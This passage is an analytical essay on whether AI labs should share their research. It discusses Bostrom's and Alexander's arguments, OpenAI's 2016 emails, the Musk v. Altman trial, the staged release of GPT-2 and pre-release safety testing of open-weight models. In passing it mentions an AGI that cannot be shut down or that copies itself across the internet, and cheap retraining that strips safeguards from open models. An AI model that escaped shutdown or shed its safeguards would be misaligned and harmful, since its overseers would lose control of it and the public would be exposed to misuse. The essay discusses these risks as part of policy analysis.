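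Over the medium term, sharing affects how much new research people do. A company that cannot profit from its ideas may invest less in finding them. Some incentives remain, because copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start, and because able young researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation. Bostrom could not tell whether a rule forcing every lab to share would speed up or slow down progress. He thought a voluntary decision by one lab, like OpenAI's, would probably speed it up, and that faster progress would probably be good over this period.

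In the long term, the value of developing AI faster depends on whose interests count. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the population dies each year. If superintelligence could greatly extend life, people who care mainly about those now living have a strong reason to hurry. People who give future generations equal weight should care more about avoiding extinction. But Bostrom expected openness to change the pace only modestly, and worried more that it would make the race closer. A lab in a close race has no time for tests, and may be unable to adopt safety measures that weaken its AI without falling behind. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a lab with a big lead could use it.

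He agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise AI, but he found an exception. In his simple model, an AI requires several key ideas, and each researcher has some chance of finding each one. In an example with invented numbers, a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any given idea in time, and a team of ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the AI needs three ideas and nobody shares, the lone researcher has a 0.1% chance of finding all three and the team has about a 28% chance, so the team is 276 times as likely to succeed. If everyone shares and only one idea is missing, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to succeed.

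If hardware is plentiful and only one insight is missing, openness could make it more likely that a few people end up controlling the future, which is what OpenAI wanted to prevent. If computing power is the main constraint, as it has largely been since 2015, sharing ideas gives more influence to whoever already has money and hardware.

Sharing can also help with safety. Bostrom thought people fool themselves more easily about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works, so safety research may gain more from outside critics than research on making AI work. Disclosing what an AI can do makes it easier for a government to see when to intervene, whereas releasing the code spreads the work too widely for a government to take it over. Alexander was counting on governments to restrain companies, so he had good reason to want labs to disclose their AIs' abilities even while they kept the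 designs secret.

Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, tried to turn this kind of distinction into guidelines in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna 2016), named after the mathematical term for a set that is both closed and open. She wanted labs to share papers and data, but not all the code needed to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Anyone with enough computing power could run that code, and might be unable to shut the program down or stop it copying itself across the internet.

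Krakovna suggested publishing the code for the objective function, which defines the AI's goal, without the optimisation code that makes the AI good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goal reflected society's values.

This fits modern AI badly. Developers train a language model partly by having it predict text, and you would learn very little about how the model will treat people from reading the code for that objective. Krakovna also thought papers were fairly safe to share because it is hard to reproduce an AI from a paper alone, but that difficulty hinders amateurs much more than a rival lab full of experts. Her general approach still seems better than asking whether AI as a whole should be open or closed.

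### The Model T nuke

Alexander introduced his argument with an alternative history. H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. In Alexander's version, some rich and clever people take this seriously a few years later and fear that the first country with a bomb will rule the world. They start their own research project and learn that the bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one nation to monopolise. So they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T car engine. A bomb built slightly wrong usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. They post instructions to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

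He returned to the comparison later in the essay, concluding that AI "probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should."

Alexander's story covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse, since the households in it may all be well-meaning. People often shorten it to "you wouldn't give everyone nukes", which leaves out accidents because an ordinary bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it. If each builder has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster, ten builders have about a 1% chance of causing at least one, and a thousand builders have a 63% chance. With AI the chances may not be independent, because builders who copy the same design share its flaws, which is a reason to test the design before publishing it.

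Alexander's argument also depends on accidents because real nuclear history doesn't support it very well. He noted that America once had the only nuclear weapons and, apart from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly failed to press its advantage. The Soviets stole the plans, other countries followed, and "things are pretty okay". He meant that a brief monopoly is tolerable, but his example also suggests that we can survive several countries having the bomb, which is closer to what Musk and Altman wanted for AI.

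Even when only America had nuclear weapons, the situation was tenser than Alexander implied. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. America later considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country that nears a monopoly on superintelligence to face sabotage from its rivals.

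AI resembles the Model T nuke least in cost, because the nuke is cheap to build and the most advanced AI models need enormous computing power to train. Alexander has since admitted this in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He explains that he and others objected to OpenAI's plan because they did not yet know about "compute, training, or scaling", and assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone with a copy to become a leading lab. Today someone with an open-weight model can use it, but mostly can't build a better one.

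In the story, a bomb built wrong destroys a hemisphere. Whether AI built wrong would also be catastrophic is part of the dispute about control, and none of the many AI failures so far has done damage on that scale. A better match may be Bostrom's example in which biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a microbe that devastates the natural world but very expensive to protect against it. If many independent groups can make the microbe, somebody will probably release it, whether by accident, as blackmail or in a war.

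The closest match with nuclear weapons is that nobody can undo publication. Copies of an open-weight model spread quickly, and people can cheaply retrain it to remove its safeguards. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, thousands of altered versions are already available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Unlike a bomb, a model loses much of its value as better ones appear. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus will still be able to do so when it is obsolete.

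Unlike the Model T nuke, AI also has everyday uses. A household that never receives the bomb instructions loses nothing, but Alexander's story leaves out that withholding AI means fewer useful programs, less research and more dependence on a few companies.

A bomb of your own also can't protect you from your neighbour's, whereas AI can find and repair the weaknesses that another AI would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think defenders can do fairly well with frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. But power and water systems may go unpatched for years, and cures take much longer to develop than an engineered virus takes to spread.

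### How others used the comparison

In March 2024 the investors Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued about open AI on X, as Confino (2024) reported in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*. Khosla's firm had put $50 million into OpenAI, which had by then moved away from openness. Khosla asked, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" when Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source.

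Khosla's reason was that America was in a "tech economic war with China". He was not talking about accidents, and he said advanced AI should not slow down. Alexander had wanted secrecy to give a careful builder time for tests, whereas Khosla wanted it so that America would win the race, which could easily leave less time for testing.

Andreessen replied by taking the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he argued, OpenAI would need strict vetting, constant surveillance and armed guards. He said it instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", and he assumed China was downloading American AI research every night. He then said "AI isn't nukes, it's math" and called the whole comparison absurd.

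The slogan is weak, since bomb design also involves a lot of mathematics and bombs still kill people. His point about security is much better, although he gave no evidence for the nightly downloads. If a rival state can steal a lab's work, secrecy mostly keeps that work from academics and hobbyists. Dr. Good then loses their help without keeping his lead over the most capable Dr. Amoral.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this. They think it implausible that American companies could keep their secrets from another superpower, but they aim to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. They want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium. They also want an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They argue that released weights would be "irreversibly proliferated" and that terrorists are far more likely than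 states to make bioweapons.

Their plan to control chips depends on AI needing a scarce ingredient, and the Model T nuke in Alexander's story is frightening because it needs none. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that chips cannot fill the role uranium does for nuclear weapons. Smugglers have already taken advanced chips to China, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips people need. If that is correct, the plan is less likely to work, but AI is also more like the Model T nuke.

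Other objections in the same commentary count against both comparisons. AI is useful almost everywhere, while nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. The value of AI also rises by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. The commentary allows that superintelligence, which Alexander was writing about, might be an exception.

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, defended them in 2026 after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos led to renewed calls for restrictions. According to the summary in 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he argues that downloading a model's weights is not enough to match its performance, because the user also needs computing power and supporting software. These needs should stop many amateurs, but not a well-funded criminal group.

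Hendrycks and colleagues offer a more useful test than asking whether AI is like a nuclear weapon. They would share a technology widely if it mainly helps defenders, and restrict it if it mainly helps attackers and could cause a catastrophe. The answer can differ for hacking, biology and office work. But one model may be good at all three, so a lab that releases it to help people fix their software may also be releasing expert-level skill in virology.

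Alexander no longer wants to treat open models like bombs, and on Astral Codex Ten he calls himself neutral. He accepts that they could make the difference between people being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", a danger he mostly dismissed in 2015. He expects criminals to misuse them, but thinks governments will ban them after the first serious attack, long before society collapses. He would rather campaigners saved their influence for the risk of an AI takeover, which might come without warning. He admits that AI might improve so fast that the first biological attack is a huge one. A ban would also come too late to stop criminals from using models they had already downloaded.

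## 2016 to 2026: how the argument reached OpenAI, and what followed

Alexander hoped that OpenAI's founders knew something he did not. Sixteen days after he published his essay, one of their main competitors sent it to them and asked for a reply.

### The emails of 2 January 2016

Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. On 2 January 2016 he emailed Musk about OpenAI. He had seen Musk and Altman "extolling the virtues of open sourcing AI" in interviews, and presumed they realised that this would not "magically solve the safety problem". He thought there were many good arguments that their approach was "actually very dangerous". He wrote that Alexander's post explained some of the more obvious ones, and that he would be interested to hear Musk's counter-arguments.

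Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that collects emails from court records, has the full exchange. Musk forwarded the message within six minutes to Altman and two other co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever, a leading researcher whom OpenAI had just hired from Google, answered in under 50 minutes. His one-sentence summary of the post was that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything makes it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind.

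He added that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". For now, he thought sharing everything was definitely the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever understood the argument well. He mentioned the hardware, which Alexander had given Dr. Amoral without discussing it. But he wrote "unscrupulous" where Alexander had worried mainly about carelessness, and he did not say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was. He disputed none of the steps, and the published exchange contains no counter-arguments for Hassabis.

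His plan depends on OpenAI noticing that it is getting close, and in a hard takeoff it might notice too late to become less open. The plan also conflicts with Altman's public promise, three weeks earlier, to share everything. By Bostrom's reasoning, OpenAI had made no credible promise to share advanced AI even in its first month.

In public, the founders had defended openness as a protection against tyranny and misuse, but Sutskever's only reason was recruitment. That fits Alexander's guess that the founders were desperate for outside help, and so do other emails from the lawsuit. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told its staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" and that hiring the best people mattered most. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the whole staff.

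The emails show that the founders knew Alexander's argument almost from the start and that Sutskever accepted part of it. Musk apparently did too, though his one-word reply leaves it unclear how much he was agreeing with. This doesn't prove that the post caused OpenAI to stop being open. In June 2015, six months before the post, Altman had written to Musk that they would keep discussing what to open-source and what not to. In November he planned to write into the bylaws that the board must approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. On paper, at least, that is roughly the process for holding back results that Alexander hoped OpenAI had.

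By March 2016 Brockman was ready to say some of this publicly. Musk approved his proposal to tell a Wired fact-checker that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

### A warning from a rival

Hassabis had his own reasons to dislike OpenAI's openness, which helped a competitor recruit and made secretive labs look bad. According to AIChief's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of a Verge report, Brockman told Musk a few months later that Google's policy staff wanted to talk. They feared that OpenAI would persuade the public "that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI".

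This shows why Musk might not have found the argument reassuring, though it doesn't refute it. Hassabis may have seen DeepMind as Dr. Good, with a lead that other people's openness would destroy, but Musk was not at all sure that Hassabis was good. Brockman testified that at a dinner about AI, the first question he remembered Musk asking was, "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Hibbard had asked how anyone could tell the careful builder from the dangerous one, and Musk and Hassabis could not settle that question between themselves, let alone for the public.

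### Musk v. Altman

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024. He accused it of betraying its non-profit mission and sought more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). OpenAI's lawyers said he had lost a power struggle and resented its success.

The January 2016 emails became public because of this dispute. OpenAI (2024) released them on 5 March 2024, with Hassabis's name hidden, as evidence that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Its statement quoted Sutskever on becoming less open, followed by Musk's reply, "Yup". The Sutskever quotation stopped just before his words about recruitment, which were included in the emails released with the statement. Documents from the court case named Hassabis in 2026.

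The trial opened in Oakland on 28 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that, in closing arguments, Musk's side said OpenAI's leaders had neither open-sourced their technology nor put safety first. Alexander's main point had been that a lab might have to choose between the two.

On 18 May the jury decided that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours and served only as advisers, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted their verdict. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late* (2026) notes that the decision left Musk's main arguments largely unaddressed. It therefore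 did not establish whether OpenAI had ever been obliged to be open.

### Was a second laboratory the real mistake?

Alexander had objected to OpenAI sharing its work. In 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman went further in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* and objected to its existence.

Hoffman wrote that DeepMind used to have a comfortable lead, so its researchers could have stopped to check their work if they thought they were about to do something dangerous. With a credible competitor, they no longer have that time. If OpenAI fears that DeepMind is about to run an unsafe AI, it might skip some safety steps to get there first. DeepMind trusts itself more than it trusts OpenAI, so it would then hurry too. Like Alexander, Hoffman thought publishing the results would make this worse.

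The 2013 model of the race supports him, because a smaller gap between the teams makes the leader take fewer precautions. At full enmity, a new rival that cuts the gap from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%, even if it publishes nothing.

There was plenty of enmity toward DeepMind. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes Musk's February 2016 complaint that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress". Two years later his colleague Shivon Zilis told him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down.

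Hoffman thought it more likely that neither lab was working on anything very relevant to superintelligence. In that case he considered publication good, but worried that OpenAI would draw money and attention away from research on control. Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, in exchange for a board seat. Given how far language models have come since, the possibility he thought less likely but worried about more now looks like the right one.

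His argument assumes that DeepMind would have used its lead for safety and that no other serious competitor would have appeared. Altman had assumed that others would join the race. In May 2015 he told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. If he was right, the race would have happened without OpenAI, only later.

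Musk now seems to agree with at least part of Hoffman's case. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He runs a competing AI company and had just lost his lawsuit, so he is not a neutral judge of OpenAI, but he was also criticising his own decision.

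### OpenAI becomes less open

The first formal change came in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected to share more research on safety, policy and standards. This is close to Bostrom's advice to treat openness about safety separately from other openness.

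The Charter also contains a partial answer to Hoffman. OpenAI promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Coming close would typically mean having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise would remove the pressure to cut corners only if OpenAI trusted the other project, and the emails suggest that its founders would have struggled to trust DeepMind.

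In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder then working at Tesla, privately gave Musk another reason for OpenAI to publish less. A transcript posted by the GitHub user sdan (2024) includes his email about Google's advantages. Karpathy argued that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale. He wrote that new algorithms "are inert without the scale to also make them scary". Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it exactly right.

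Karpathy's email describes a version of Alexander's race in which publication helps whoever has the most computers. A careless large company would still be a worry, but an amateur with the same paper could do almost nothing. OpenAI had reached a similar view of hardware by early 2017, when it concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars a year. The non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, despite the $1 billion announced in 2015. A company that needs billions from investors also has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret.

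The first big test of the new policy was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, releasing a paper and a much smaller model but withholding the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It quoted the Charter's sentence about publishing less, and called the decision an experiment that might be wrong.

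These worries were about people deliberately misusing the model, as Dr. Evil would. Nobody at OpenAI suggested that GPT-2 might escape control, so the company's first well-known refusal to share had little to do with the danger Alexander had described.

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In May it published a model with 345 million parameters and gave the bigger ones to selected partners to study. It released the full model on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model themselves. The delay probably did little harm, and perhaps little good. It did show that a lab could withhold a model for nine months and still release it later, whereas a lab cannot take back a model it has already released.

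Altman later considered using an open release against competitors. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board to say that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, and to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". (Stability AI was a start-up known for its open image generator.) He said this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced the email from the court documents.

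In 2015 Altman had wanted openness so that there would be many AIs, but here he wanted it partly so that there would be fewer AI companies. Someone who shares Alexander's fears might prefer the second reason, since a free model that makes it hard for new competitors to raise money could reduce the number of companies in the race. But it would do so by protecting OpenAI's position, and the public had no way of knowing that this was one of the aims.

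OpenAI did not release such a model at the time. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and design, the hardware, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, but did not say how much each mattered. The public could buy access to the AI without learning how OpenAI had made it, much as Sutskever had proposed in 2016.

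Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", and still warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. He does not mention open weights as a way to avoid that future. He calls the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced", but credits that fear with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing each new level of AI so that society can adjust before the next. This makes sense in a slow takeoff, but in a hard takeoff there may be no time to adjust between levels. And if people can use AI only through a company's service, they depend on that company in a way that Altman wanted to prevent in 2015.

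### Open-weight models and the careless builder

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. By then Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, were making most of the strongest open models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average.

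Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to measure the worst that somebody could do with it by retraining it to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. It did slightly better than existing open models on some biological tasks, but did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release gpt-oss.

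Retraining the model before release was a good idea, because somebody else was sure to do it afterwards. The comparison with o3 is also useful, because it sets a limit that stays the same whatever competitors release. The comparison with other open models is weaker. Once one lab has published a dangerous model, the next can always say that its own adds only a little danger, and these small increases can add up to a large one.

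The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts produced for governments in February 2026, also notes that people can run open-weight models where no company is watching. This makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace, so it is difficult to say how much harm the models have already done.

Alexander predicted that sharing would let the most careless builder take the lead. So far that has not happened. Some of the people who strip the safeguards from open models must be very careless, but none has used a downloaded model to overtake the leading labs. They lack the computing power to build the next model, as one would expect from Karpathy's email.

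A three-month gap is still short for Dr. Good, who needed 24 months for his tests in the earlier example. If a closed lab discovers that its newest model is dangerous, the world may have only about three months before anyone can download something similar. That would be enough only if the takeoff were slow, or if governments acted on the first warning.

Secrecy also hasn't given any careful lab the long, quiet lead that Alexander wanted it to protect. OpenAI stopped publishing its designs, but its former staff founded Anthropic, Musk started xAI, and Google kept building its own models. The leading developers are large companies that share much less than OpenAI promised to in 2015, and they are rushing because they compete with one another.
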